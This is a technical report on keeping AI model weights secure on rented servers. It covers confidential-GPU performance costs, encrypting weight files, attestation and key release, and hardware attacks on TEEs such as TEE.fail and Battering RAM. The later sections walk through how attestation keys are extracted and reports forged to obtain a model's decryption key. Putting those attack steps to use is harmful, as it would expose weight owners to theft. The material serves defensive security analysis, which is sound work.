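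An accelerator with native support can itself block the host from reading its memory and sign a statement about its firmware that a remote owner can check. Nvidia's GPUs have this support, but they still depend on the processor for the reasons given above. A developer could keep its most valuable weights on chips with native support and run less sensitive models on the others, though it would lose some of the flexibility it sought by buying several kinds of chip.

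### Why the slowdown varies

Confidential mode barely affects the computation itself. On a B300, Yin and Wang measured large matrix multiplications, the main work of a language model, at 99.8% of normal speed. The cost comes from encrypting the commands and data that enter and leave the GPU. If C is the normal time for one step of the model's work and E is the extra time that encryption adds, then

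slowdown = E ÷ C

Asad and Grunseid report that on one B200, confidential mode added about 12 microseconds each time the processor told the GPU to start a piece of work. The program vLLM sent about 185 such commands to produce the next token for eight simultaneous requests. E was therefore 185 × 12 microseconds, or 2.2 milliseconds. Without confidential mode, this step took 4.5 milliseconds, so the formula gives a slowdown of 49%. They measured a 50% slowdown, which reduced output by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens a second.

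Serving more requests at once gives the GPU more work per command. If C rises to 22 milliseconds and the number of commands stays the same, the slowdown falls to 10%. Software can also bundle many commands into one, which reduces E. In a simulated model with 181 commands per step, bundling them all reduced the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

How much large transfers slow a job depends on how long the GPU computes between them. Yin and Wang found that confidential mode cut the speed of copying data to a B300 from 55 to 11 gigabytes a second, so each gigabyte took about 0.07 seconds longer. That is a 70% slowdown if the GPU then computes for 0.1 seconds, but only 0.7% if it computes for 10 seconds. Weights cross this connection once and can then stay in GPU memory for weeks, but services that keep moving saved conversation data between the processor and the GPU incur the delay each time. In one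 test of such transfers, the wait for the first token rose from 405 to 935 milliseconds.

A faster GPU shortens computation time but does little to reduce the time added by the encrypted connection. Yin and Wang measured a performance loss of about 10% on the RTX Pro 6000, a slower Blackwell GPU, and 26% on the B300 with the same kind of workload. Chip makers will have to speed up the encrypted connection as well, or the percentage loss may keep growing.

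Encrypting traffic between GPUs adds overhead that larger batches of requests do not eliminate, because they also increase the amount of data to encrypt. Asad and Grunseid found that NVLink encryption reduced transfer speeds by roughly 11% to 18%. Splitting the model in ways that need less communication between GPUs reduces this overhead.

### Measured performance

Early studies of the H100 found that computation ran within a few percent of normal speed. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that one of these studies, Zhu et al. (2024), identified data transfer between processor and GPU as an important source of overhead. Tests from 2026 cover faster chips, larger models and several GPUs working together. The table below gives the number of requests the system handles at once, which roughly sets the batch size. Nvidia's figures come from *Hardware-Rooted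 AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, a post on its developer site.

| Measured by | Chips | Model and load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, 64 requests, standard software | 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, 1 to 32 requests, modified software | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), 32 requests | 1.5% |
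| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 requests | 2.8% to 3.6% |
| Yin and Wang | One B300 | Qwen3.6-27B, 128 requests, default settings | 21% |
| Yin and Wang | One B300 | Qwen3.6-27B, 128 requests, changed scheduling | 9% |
| Yin and Wang | One H200 | Qwen3.6-27B, best setting in each mode | 10% |
| Nvidia | B300 server, number of GPUs not given | Qwen3.5-397B, 4 to 256 requests | 1.0% to 7.5% |

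Software accounts for most of the difference between 39% and under 1%. Model-serving programs normally prepare the next step while the GPU is still sending back the last token. In confidential mode, the program has to wait for that transfer to finish, so the GPU sits idle. Asad and Grunseid moved the waiting to a separate worker thread, and most of the loss disappeared. They tested different models before and after the change, so the two rows are not exactly comparable.

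Yin and Wang found a similar problem in vLLM. Its default scheduling tries to overlap copies that confidential mode forces to run one at a time. Turning this scheduling off raised output from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens a second, which is 9% below the 4,522 of the fastest unprotected setup. They also wrote a patch of about 30 lines. Their figures show that the patched system reached 92% of unprotected speed at 512 requests, which closes about half of the gap, although they describe the patch as recovering up to 92% of it. Most of their B300 results come from single runs, so small differences mean little.

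The loss also depends on the length of the answer. With eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid measured a 14% loss when MiniMax-M2.7 generated 256 tokens per answer and about 1% when it generated 2,048. Reading the prompt requires heavy traffic between GPUs, and a longer answer spreads that overhead over more tokens. Training involves such traffic throughout. A training step for a 41-billion-parameter model on eight B200s took 13% longer in confidential mode with 16-bit numbers and 24% longer with 8-bit numbers.

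Nvidia advertises up to 98% of normal performance, which is at the favourable end of its own results. Some of its tests showed losses of 2% or less, but throughput fell by 7.5% at 128 requests with prompts and answers of 1,024 tokens each. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai and Yin and Wang work at Phala, so they are independent of Nvidia but have their own reasons to want confidential computing to look practical. Both pairs still reported large losses as well as small ones, which makes their results more credible.

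None of these tests used a trillion-parameter model. For the 1-terabyte model on eight Blackwell GPUs, a loss of 3% to 8% seems a fair guess if engineers tune the software well, but poor settings could make the loss several times larger. If the developer pays $20 million a year for hosting and has to rent extra machines to make up the difference, a 3% loss would cost about $600,000 a year. The 21% loss that Yin and Wang measured with default settings would cost more than $5 million a year.

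### Operating costs

Customers may be able to run a model in confidential mode without changing its code, as Nvidia says, but the best results above required changes to the serving software. Those changes were not yet standard in mid-2026, so a developer may have to maintain its own version of the software for a while. The modified software handles readable weights, so the model owner has to review it as carefully as the original.

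Loading a model can also take much longer than necessary. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, a model of about 63 gigabytes, onto a confidential B300 with vLLM's default method. A loader designed for confidential mode took 8.4 seconds. At those speeds, loading 1 terabyte would take about 75 minutes with the default method and a little over 2 minutes with the specialized loader. The difference matters when a machine fails or demand rises suddenly and the developer needs another copy of the model quickly.

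Engineers lose some of their usual tools when a GPU runs in confidential mode. Profilers cannot trace its programs, and ordinary GPU timers sometimes return negative values. Software that uses those timers to find the fastest way to do a calculation can select a slower one without reporting an error, unless someone adapts it. Detailed timing requires a debug mode that an owner would be unwise to use with real weights, so staff may have to reproduce a fault on a test machine with a less valuable model.

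Updates also take more coordination. Owners need to install fixes promptly when researchers find flaws in TDX or SEV-SNP, but the owner must approve each new version of the firmware or software before the machine can receive the key. If the owner is slow to approve it, the provider must either postpone the security fix or take the model offline.

Confidential mode also narrows the choice of hardware, because a provider with Hopper or Blackwell GPUs needs Intel processors with TDX or AMD processors with SEV. It blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network card, so when a service spreads one model over several servers, the data has to pass through the main processor and the slow encrypted buffers. Many large services use one group of machines to process prompts and another to generate answers, which requires fast transfers between the two. Asad and Grunseid expect this arrangement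 to be harder in confidential mode but did not measure the effect on performance, so the published results give little indication of how the largest services would perform.

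## Attestation and the release of decryption keys

Memory isolation is useful only if the weights go to a machine that has it turned on and runs the right software. The model owner checks this through attestation before releasing the decryption key. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force reference document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, lists protecting a machine-learning model as a typical use of attestation. It defines three roles: the attester is the machine that produces the evidence, the verifier checks the evidence, and the relying party uses the result to decide what to do. For model weights, the attester is the server that will run the model, and the relying party is the key management service (KMS) that holds the keys.

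The program that decrypts and runs the model, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic call a loader, starts without any of the owner's secrets and has to request the key. It starts from an image file that the provider stores and can read. If the owner hid the key in that file, anyone with the file could find it by reverse-engineering.

### Encrypting the 1-terabyte file

The owner encrypts the weights with a data key, typically 32 bytes long, and encrypts the data key with a wrapping key that stays in the KMS. The encrypted data key, known as the wrapped key, can be stored beside the encrypted weights on the provider's disk. To replace the wrapping key, the owner has to re-encrypt only the data key, not the 1-terabyte file of weights.

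A common choice for encrypting the weights is AES-GCM, which both hides data and detects changes to it. Dworkin (2007), in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, the specification from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), limits one message to

2³⁹ − 256 bits = 68,719,476,704 bytes

or about 68.7 gigabytes. (Dworkin's introduction gives the limit as about 64 gigabytes because it counts a gigabyte as 2³⁰ bytes.)

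AES-GCM splits the data into 16-byte blocks and numbers them with a 32-bit counter. The counter has about 4.3 billion values, enough for 68.7 gigabytes of data. The cipher encrypts each block's counter value to produce a mask of random-looking bits, then combines the mask with the block. Beyond 68.7 gigabytes, the counter would repeat, and so would the masks. An attacker could then combine two encrypted blocks that share a mask to cancel it and see how the original blocks differ.

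The owner must split 1 terabyte of weights into at least 15 separately encrypted parts, because each part can hold at most 68.7 gigabytes.

Each part also needs its own initialization vector, a starting value that the owner must never use twice with the same key. Dworkin calls this rule almost as important as keeping the key secret. If the owner adjusts the model slightly and encrypts the new version with the old key and starting values, both versions are masked with the same bits. Someone with both encrypted files could then compare them and see exactly which bits of the weights had changed.

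For each part, AES-GCM produces a tag, a short checksum that nobody can compute without the key. If someone has altered the part, the tag no longer matches and decryption fails. The tag can also cover unencrypted labels, which the owner should use to record the model version and part number. Otherwise, the provider could reorder the parts, or replace one with a part of an older version encrypted under the same key, and decryption would still succeed.

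The model must be split into at least fifteen parts, and most engineers would choose more. The loader should not use any of a part before checking its tag, so with 68.7-gigabyte parts it would have to hold a lot of unchecked data. Splitting the model into 1,000 parts of 1 gigabyte each makes them easier to handle.

Encrypting the model in very small parts runs into a different limit. With AES-GCM, one key can encrypt only 2³² messages (about 4.3 billion) if the starting values are random, according to NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025). Split into parts of 4,096 bytes, the 1-terabyte model is 244 million messages, so one key could encrypt the whole model only 17 times, or about four months of weekly versions. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that weights are more likely than most data to exceed such limits because the files are so large. The simplest remedy is to use a new data key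 for every version. AWS KMS goes further by deriving a new key for each encryption.

### Measuring the software at startup

The provider copies the encrypted parts to its storage and starts a confidential virtual machine from the loader's image. The hardware measures the virtual machine's initial contents before any of its code runs. Each stage of the startup then measures the next one before starting it, as Birkholz and colleagues describe for a typical computer. The first code measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel, and the kernel can measure the application.

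The hardware stores these measurements in registers that software can add to but cannot overwrite. Each addition follows the formula

new value = hash(old value, measurement of the next component)

If the provider substitutes a kernel that copies memory to disk, the bootloader records that kernel's measurement before starting it. The kernel can add more measurements, but it cannot restore the value that the original kernel would have produced. Intel's TDX has one measurement for the initial contents and four registers for later additions, all 48 bytes long, according to *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft specification by engineers at Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia.

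The measurement does not need to include the weights, because the AES-GCM tags already protect them from changes. The same measured loader can therefore run many models, and the owner does not have to approve new software each time they update the weights.

### Requesting the key

The loader has no direct connection to the outside world, so the provider's software relays its messages to the KMS. The exchange has to be safe even if the provider reads every message and changes some of them.

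1. The KMS sends the loader a nonce, a random number that it has not used before.
2. The loader creates a temporary key pair inside the TEE. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key, which never leaves the TEE, can decrypt it.
3. The loader gives the processor the nonce and the public key. The processor signs them together with the measurements. A TDX report has only 64 bytes for such additions, so the loader can supply a hash of the two values and send the values separately.
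4. The KMS checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip. It follows a chain of certificates from the chip's signing key to the chip maker's root key and makes sure that the maker has not revoked any of them.
5. The KMS compares the measurements with the owner's approved list and checks the nonce, the firmware version and whether debug mode is off.
6. The loader sends the wrapped data key. The KMS decrypts it with the wrapping key, encrypts it again with the temporary public key and returns it.
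7. The loader recovers the data key with its private key, reads the 15 parts from storage, checks their tags and decrypts the weights inside the TEE.

The processor has to sign the public key because the provider could otherwise replace it with its own key and decrypt the data key that the KMS returns. Each report also needs a new nonce. Without one, someone who extracted the temporary private key from an old session could resubmit that session's report and decrypt the reply.

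The KMS needs to check separately for debug mode, because the hardware will issue a valid attestation report even for a virtual machine that protects nothing. In TDX's debug mode, the hypervisor can read the virtual machine's private memory. The report includes a flag showing that the mode is on, but the flag helps only if the KMS checks it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list faulty checking by the KMS as a serious risk in its own right. A KMS that verifies the signature incorrectly could accept a malicious loader on uncompromised hardware.

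Only a few kilobytes pass through the KMS in this exchange. The 1 terabyte of weights travels from the provider's storage to the loader without passing through the KMS. A small KMS in the owner's office can therefore control machines on another continent.

### Checking the processor and the accelerators together

These steps check the processor, but the owner also needs evidence about the GPUs, because a genuine confidential virtual machine could be using a GPU with its protections turned off. Evidence about the GPUs alone would not be enough either, because they still depend on the processor's TEE (Intel, 2026).

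To use Intel's attestation service, the virtual machine collects one report from the processor and one from each GPU. Intel checks the processor's report and forwards the GPU reports to Nvidia's service, which compares their measurements with the values Nvidia has published for approved firmware and drivers. One request can cover up to eight GPUs, enough for the 1-terabyte model on a Blackwell server. The combined result includes an overall pass or fail and details for each GPU, such as its firmware version and whether debugging is disabled.

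Intel's sample result also shows why the KMS has to check for revoked certificates. The GPU's certificate in the sample is valid until December 31, 9999, so it will not expire in time to stop someone who extracts the GPU's signing key. The owner depends on Nvidia to discover the theft and revoke the certificate.

All eight GPUs must pass attestation. If seven pass and the eighth has debugging enabled, releasing the key could expose the 125 gigabytes of weights on that chip. Kostal and colleagues therefore specify that the KMS should release the key only if the verifier has approved every component and established that they belong together.

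Valid reports alone do not establish that the components belong together. A dishonest provider could try to combine a report from the virtual machine with reports from eight protected GPUs in another server, and then connect the virtual machine to eight unprotected ones. The format that Kostal and colleagues propose has an optional field for whether the components are provably connected, with the possible values "true", "false" and "unknown". An owner should release the key only if this field is present and "true".

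The draft is less suited to very large models. It assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data over direct connections such as NVLink, but the 1-terabyte model cannot run on eight GPUs unless they exchange intermediate results. A passing result under this draft would not show whether that traffic is protected, so the owner would also have to confirm that NVLink encryption is on. The result describes the machine only as it was when the verifier's evidence was collected. If the provider adds a GPU afterwards, the virtual machine has to block it or repeat attestation.

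Joint attestation also makes the service depend on the chip makers' servers. Intel warns that if Nvidia's service is unavailable, Intel's service returns an error and no attestation result. Machines that already have the weights can keep running, but new ones cannot start. Intel offers a local verifier that avoids the request to Nvidia's service, although it still needs Nvidia's reference values and certificate status.

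### Where to put the KMS

In June 2025 Anthropic wrote that the decision whether to trust an environment "ultimately rests on the keyserver". Anyone who controls the keyserver can therefore bypass attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put the keyserver.

| Location of the KMS | Who can change the release policy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's cloud | The owner's cloud administrators and, in effect, the provider | The provider controls the service that holds the wrapping key |
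| The model owner's machine | The owner's administrators | The owner has to build, protect and operate the KMS |
| Inside the TEE | Whoever the code in the TEE permits | A restart can destroy the keys |

A KMS in the provider's cloud is the easiest to set up, because large cloud companies already sell one that supports attestation. The owner writes a policy that allows decryption only for a TEE with an approved measurement. An administrator can change this policy, however.

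An attacker who steals the password of the owner's cloud administrator can copy the 15 encrypted parts and the wrapped data key from storage. They can then add a line to the policy that lets their own account use the wrapping key without attestation. The KMS unwraps the data key for them, and they decrypt the weights on an ordinary computer. The attack succeeds even though the TEE works as designed, because it bypasses the TEE entirely.

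The owner can make unauthorized changes to the key release policy harder by requiring two people to approve any change and by sending an alert when one occurs. These controls help against a stolen password, but much less against the provider, which operates the KMS and could bypass the policy. A provider may have designed its KMS so that staff cannot do this, as Amazon says of its Nitro machines. But the owner is then relying on the provider's description of its own controls, which attestation was supposed to make unnecessary.

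If the owner runs the KMS on their own machine, the provider cannot edit the policy or read the wrapping key. But the owner then has the difficult engineering work of protecting the keys, verifying attestation reports correctly and securing a connection that now crosses the internet. They can buy software that does some of this work. Nvidia's *Reference Implementations* describes a setup in which software from the security company Fortanix manages and releases the keys, and says other key managers could do the same job. The owner's administrators remain a weak point, and Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats its design does not protect against.

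The last option is to run the KMS inside the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret RAND's two highest security levels as requiring this. The key is generated inside the TEE and never leaves it, so an administrator cannot steal it. But some TEEs have no persistent storage that the host cannot read. If the KMS restarts in one of these, it loses the key, and the encrypted weights are unusable until someone encrypts them again from another copy. The owner can either keep the KMS running continuously or store a second copy of the weights, which then needs its own protection.

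Even if the KMS runs in a TEE, someone still has to approve updates. If the list of approved loaders is fixed in the code, the owner cannot install a security fix without replacing the KMS. If the code lets someone change the list, an attacker will try to impersonate that person. The provider also has physical possession of the hardware, so one successful attack on the TEE could expose both the weights and the key that protects other copies of them.

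For the 1-terabyte model in someone else's data centre, a KMS on the owner's machine seems the best choice for now. The provider then has no say in releasing the key, and the owner's staff are probably already responsible for the original weights. The owner could improve this arrangement by splitting control of the key between organisations. Anthropic has said it is exploring systems in which other parties check the code and run independent key servers. If two servers each held half of the information needed to unwrap the data key, an attacker would have to compromise both.

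An owner can also keep the KMS offline except when a machine needs to load the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest this for particularly dangerous models. Machines load the weights only occasionally, so a KMS that is online for ten minutes at a time would give an attacker few opportunities. This makes automatic recovery harder, because a machine that fails at night cannot reload the model until the KMS is back online.

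### Why a measurement is not enough

A matching measurement proves that the machine started the software the owner approved, but not that the software is safe. If the approved loader contains a function that writes weights to a log, every machine running it will pass attestation. The owner has to read the source code to find such a function, and weights can still leak through flaws that reviewers miss.

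Reading the source code does not fully verify what the machine runs, which is a compiled file. Whoever compiles it, or an attacker who has broken into the build computer, could add code that is not in the source. The altered file's measurement would then go on the approved list, and the file would pass attestation.

Reproducible builds close most of this gap. The owner sets up the build so that the same source always produces the same file, bit for bit. The owner's engineers and an outside auditor then build the loader independently and compare hashes. If the hashes match, neither has secretly added anything. Compilers often insert the date or arrange files in an unpredictable order, so engineers first have to remove these differences from every stage, including compiling the program, packaging it with its libraries and producing the final image. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention Bazel,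 an open-source build tool, as one way to do this for Google's confidential-computing service. If an exact match is not possible, specialists can use analysis tools to compare the compiled file with the source, but this is slower and less certain.

Two matching builds are weak evidence if both builders used the same corrupted compiler. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk showing that build tools for an earlier Intel TEE were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, where an attacker on the network could have replaced them. The auditor should therefore get the tools from a different source where possible. The owner should also keep the loader small by leaving out unnecessary libraries, so that reviewers have less code to read and attackers have fewer places to hide a change.

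Anthropic's 2025 design reduces the amount of measured code in another way. A small loader handles the decrypted data, while most of the inference software stays outside and cannot read it. The loader accepts accelerator programs only if they are signed by Anthropic's build server, which signs code after several engineers have reviewed it. Developers can change those programs often without changing the loader's measurement. But an attacker who gained control of the signing process could also get a malicious program into the TEE without changing that measurement, so the owner has to guard the process as carefully as the KMS.

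Companies disagree about how much source code the parties need to share. Pattern Labs and Anthropic argue that the model owner, the provider and the data owner should all be able to audit the program. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* says that the parties can usually agree on signed files, measurements, permitted network connections and logging rules without unrestricted access to each other's code. It reserves source review and reproducible builds for deployments that need high assurance. Nvidia wants customers to adopt its hardware, so it has a reason to keep the requirements light. A company that spent $100 million on a model would be wise to take the stricter approach for any code that handles readable weights. Even then, it will normally have to accept the chip makers' firmware based on a signature, because they seldom publish all the source.

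### Refusing, leasing and withdrawing keys

The owner still controls which machines receive the decryption key after the system is running. If a rival buys the data-centre operator, for example, the owner can configure the key management service (KMS) to refuse all requests from that operator's machines. TDX attestation results can include an identifier for the physical machine, so the owner can also block a single server. A blocked machine cannot load the weights, or reload them after a restart.

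Machines that are already running are unaffected. They needed the key only to decrypt the weights, which are now readable in accelerator memory, and the virtual machine may still hold a copy of the data key. The KMS cannot erase either from the server. As long as the operator keeps the power on, the model can keep answering requests for weeks.

A lease gives the owner more control over running machines. The owner writes the loader so that it must regularly request permission to continue, and so that it erases the weights if permission does not arrive. The measurement shows that the machine started a loader containing this rule. The attestation results that Kostal and colleagues describe also expire, but this only limits how long a KMS may accept them. Expiry does not affect weights already loaded unless the loader enforces its own limit.

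A shorter lease lets the owner cut off access to the weights sooner but makes the service more vulnerable to KMS outages. After the owner decides to refuse renewal, the weights stay in memory for an average of 12 hours with a 24-hour lease and 30 minutes with a one-hour lease. But with a one-hour lease, if the owner's KMS fails for more than an hour, every machine erases its weights. Each then has to load 1 terabyte again, which would take about 2 to 75 minutes at the speeds Yin and Wang measured. The owner could run several copies of the KMS to make an outage less likely, but each copy gives attackers another target.

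An operator can defeat a lease by using the hypervisor to pause the virtual machine just before the lease ends, so that the loader never reaches the instruction that erases the weights. The operator cannot serve customers from a paused machine, but the weights remain in memory, open to attack. The loader also needs a clock that the host cannot set back. Leases therefore work well against a customer who has stopped paying and wants to keep using the model, but offer much less protection against an operator who is trying to extract the weights and doesn't care whether the service stays up.

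### When old software still has approval

An owner who fixes a flaw in the loader also has to withdraw approval from the flawed version. Suppose the owner approves version 1, and a researcher later finds that a malformed request makes it reveal parts of its memory. The owner releases version 2, and the provider installs it on every machine. If version 1 is still on the approved list, an attacker can start an old copy on a genuine server. The hardware reports the old copy's measurement correctly, the KMS matches it to the list and releases the key, and the attacker uses the flaw to read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "bring your own vulnerable enclave" attack ("enclave" is another word for a TEE).

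If version 1 of the loader has a flaw, deleting it from the provider's machines does not protect the model, because the loader's image is not secret and old copies are easy to find. The owner has to remove version 1's measurement from the key management service (KMS). Any machine still running version 1 then cannot reload the model after a restart. For a minor flaw, the owner can approve version 2, wait for the provider to update its machines, and then withdraw version 1. If attackers may already know about the flaw, it is safer to withdraw version 1 at once and accept some lost service.

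A provider could also reinstall old firmware with a known vulnerability. Attestation results include the firmware's security version numbers, so the owner can set a minimum. For Intel processors, the results can also list the security advisories that explain why a machine's firmware is out of date. The owner should raise the minimum after each important fix, which gives the provider a deadline for updating its machines.

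The approved list also needs protection from rollback. If a KMS inside a TEE saves its list on the provider's disk, encryption stops the provider from reading or editing it, but the provider may still be able to restore last month's copy, in which version 1 is approved. To prevent this, the KMS needs a record of which list is the latest, stored where the provider cannot roll it back, such as on a machine the owner controls.

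Withdrawing approval comes too late if the attacker already has the data key. The owner can re-encrypt the model with a new key, but the old key still decrypts the old file, and the provider or an intruder may have kept a copy of that file. The new key therefore protects only later versions of the model, provided the owner has not also encrypted them with the old key.

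## Attacks by people who control the machine

A key management service (KMS) can refuse flawed software only if the hardware's attestation reports are accurate. Someone who controls the machine can try to steal the key that signs those reports, or skip attestation and read protected memory directly. An attacker with access to the host software can change the hypervisor and firmware, possibly from another country. A technician with brief physical access can open a server and modify or replace a memory module. Specialists with long physical custody can put a server on a workbench, attach measuring equipment and repeat failed attempts.

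### Attacks through host software

A provider's administrators already have access to the host software, so confidential computing should at least withstand attacks from there. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) lists several such attacks that have broken AMD's SEV-SNP. CacheWarp rolls back part of a virtual machine's state, StackWarp corrupts the virtual machine's data or hijacks its program, and Fabricked misroutes traffic inside the chip during startup. AMD responded to such flaws with updates that raise the security version number, which lets weight owners exclude unpatched machines.

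On EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP, Shen and Qin defeated the protection that firmware version numbers provide. Each chip contains a secret root seed, which it hashes repeatedly to derive the key that signs its attestation reports. Newer firmware gets a key made with fewer hashes, so version 200 receives the result of 55 hashes and version 201 the result of 54. A thief who breaks version 200 cannot sign reports as version 201, because nobody can reverse a hash, but a thief who has the root seed can sign as any version.

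Shen and Qin extracted the seed from an EPYC 7413 without physical access. They needed full control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware, which a server's remote-management controller can provide. They ran their own code on the chip's security processor through a flaw AMD had announced in 2021, then exploited missing write protection on the permanent memory that holds the seed. They did not show the attack on later generations.

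AMD replied in April 2026 that no action was necessary because the attack depended on the earlier flaw. This is a weak answer because AMD introduced versioned keys so that breaking old firmware would not endanger newer versions. AMD also cannot change the faulty startup code in chips it has already made. An owner of valuable weights should probably refuse to release keys to Milan processors, whatever firmware they report.

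### Why repeated ciphertext leaks information

SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX encrypt memory deterministically, as does the server version of Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), an older kind of TEE that protects a single program. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that the same content at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the encryption key changes.

Suppose a program writes 3, then 7, then 3 again to one address, and the memory module receives the ciphertexts 8F, 21 and 8F. An observer cannot decrypt 8F but can see that the third value equals the first. If the observer knows from the program's code that the first value was 3, they learn that the third is also 3.

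Comparing ciphertexts is most dangerous for short secrets such as signing keys. Signing software often processes its key a few bits at a time, using each group of bits to choose an entry from a table. An observer who has recorded the ciphertext of every entry can see which one the program chose and recover the key piece by piece. Model weights give an observer less to compare, because software usually writes each weight to one address, and only once.

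Deterministic encryption without a freshness check also lets an attacker with access to the memory bus replay old ciphertext, which the processor decrypts correctly. An attacker could use this to restore an outdated list of approved loaders in a KMS running inside a TEE.

Intel accepted weaker encryption to protect more memory. The earlier SGX for personal computers changed its encryption with every write, which made it resistant to these attacks, according to Sakurai. *TEE.fail* says the move to servers was meant to raise protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

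### BadRAM, Battering RAM and WireTap

Every memory module has a small configuration chip that reports the module's size. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) made that chip report twice the real size, so that two addresses led to the same physical memory. An attacker could then use the unprotected address to read or change data that SEV-SNP protected at the other. The equipment cost about $10, according to SecurityWeek. The attacker needs brief physical access to the module, although Shen and Qin note that software alone is enough on some systems.

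BadRAM did not defeat TDX or the server version of SGX, because both check at startup for the duplicate addresses the attack relies on, as *Rogue Memory* explains. AMD has since added its own fix.

Battering RAM, by several of the same researchers, avoids the startup check. The attacker installs an interposer, a small circuit between a memory module and the processor, which stays inactive until the server has started and then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. The interposer costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university where the lead researchers work. Battering RAM broke both SEV-SNP and SGX on servers with DDR4, the previous generation of memory. On Intel machines, it let the attacker read and write SGX-protected memory at will, as Intel acknowledges. The researchers did not demonstrate it on DDR5, which current servers use.

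WireTap, an attack by a team at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observes memory traffic. The team used it to extract the SGX attestation key from a DDR4 server with a third-generation Intel Xeon processor. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the equipment cost less than $1,000, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that extracting the key took 45 minutes. With that key, an attacker can pass off an unprotected computer as genuine SGX hardware. WireTap did not break TDX, so it did not show whether the confidential virtual machines that run AI models were also vulnerable.

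| Attack | Access | Systems broken | Equipment cost | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadFuse (Shen and Qin) | Host software | AMD EPYC Milan | None | Root seed and forged reports |
| BadRAM | Brief access to a memory module, sometimes software only | AMD SEV-SNP | $10 | Access to protected memory |
| Battering RAM | One visit to plant a device | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
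| WireTap | Custody of a server for the attack | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Custody of a server for the attack | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, application keys |

### TEE.fail

In October 2025 Chuang and colleagues, who include most of the WireTap team, published an attack on DDR5 servers, which they tested on fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors. Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for observing a memory bus at around $170,000, but they spent less than $1,000 by using second-hand parts. The attacker also has to control the server's operating system, which a hostile operator already does.

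Intel uses one small program to certify the attestation keys for both SGX and TDX. Because that program's memory has the same deterministic encryption, the team could recover its secret key by observing a single signing operation. Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* quotes an estimate of three minutes for the attack, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives about 15 minutes. Either would fit into a maintenance visit if the attackers prepared their equipment beforehand.

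The server whose key was stolen was fully patched, and Intel's attestation rated it "UpToDate", the highest level of trust. With the key, the team could sign any SGX or TDX report on an unprotected computer. It produced a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, which passed verification.

The team then tested dstack, a toolkit from Phala for running programs in confidential virtual machines, which relies on both TDX and Nvidia's confidential computing. Nvidia's attestation shows that a genuine GPU is in confidential mode but not which computer it is in, so the team could present a GPU report from a different computer as its own. The forged TDX report hid the substitution, because the software that should have checked the GPU was no longer running in a TEE. Two applications, a programming notebook and a chat interface for a language model, passed attestation while running without any protection.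 An owner should rule out this mismatch between processor and GPU before releasing a key, but here the processor's evidence was also false.

Borrowing a GPU report, as in TEE.fail, puts a model's weights at risk the next time the KMS releases a key. It does not reveal the weights of a model already running on genuine, untouched hardware. TEE.fail did not read the memory of a confidential GPU or steal an Nvidia signing key.

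The team also extracted application keys from protected memory. On Intel hardware, it took a private key from a program belonging to the Secret blockchain network and used it to obtain the master key that protected the whole network's data. A model loader uses a private key in a similar way when it receives the data key from the KMS. The team did not attack such a loader, but the result suggests that even perfect protection of the attestation key would not be enough to protect the weights.

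The results on AMD hardware were narrower. Zen 5 processors have a feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from seeing encrypted memory but does not protect against a device on the memory bus. The team recovered a signing key from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, inside an SEV-SNP virtual machine, but did not extract AMD's attestation key. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, says TEE.fail took attestation keys from both companies' processors, but the researchers claim this only for Intel.

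The interposer could observe only one memory channel at a time, and an Intel server needs at least 16 channels to run TDX, so the researchers had to steer the data they wanted onto the one being observed. This is practical for a key of a few dozen bytes but would be a poor way to copy 1 terabyte of weights, so a thief would do better to steal the key and use it to decrypt the encrypted weights.

The team also attacked BuilderNet. Its developer, Flashbots, replied that the researchers had used a test copy in a laboratory, which did not represent the security of the real service. This objection is partly fair, since none of the published demonstrations involved breaking into a large cloud company's building, and none involved a secret AI model.

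### How one stolen key endangers other owners

Guarding the building that houses a model owner's servers doesn't stop an attacker who can use a different machine. Suppose the owner's KMS releases the data key to any genuine, up-to-date Intel machine that reports the approved measurement. An attacker buys one suitable server, takes it home and extracts its attestation key.

The attacker then creates a key pair on an ordinary computer and writes a false TDX report. The report lists debug mode as off and contains the owner's approved measurement, the KMS's latest nonce and the attacker's public key. The measurement is easy to obtain because the loader's image is not secret. The signature is valid and the measurement matches, so the KMS encrypts the data key with the attacker's public key and sends it. If the KMS also requires GPU evidence, the attacker can try to borrow reports from genuine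 GPUs, as Chuang and colleagues did.

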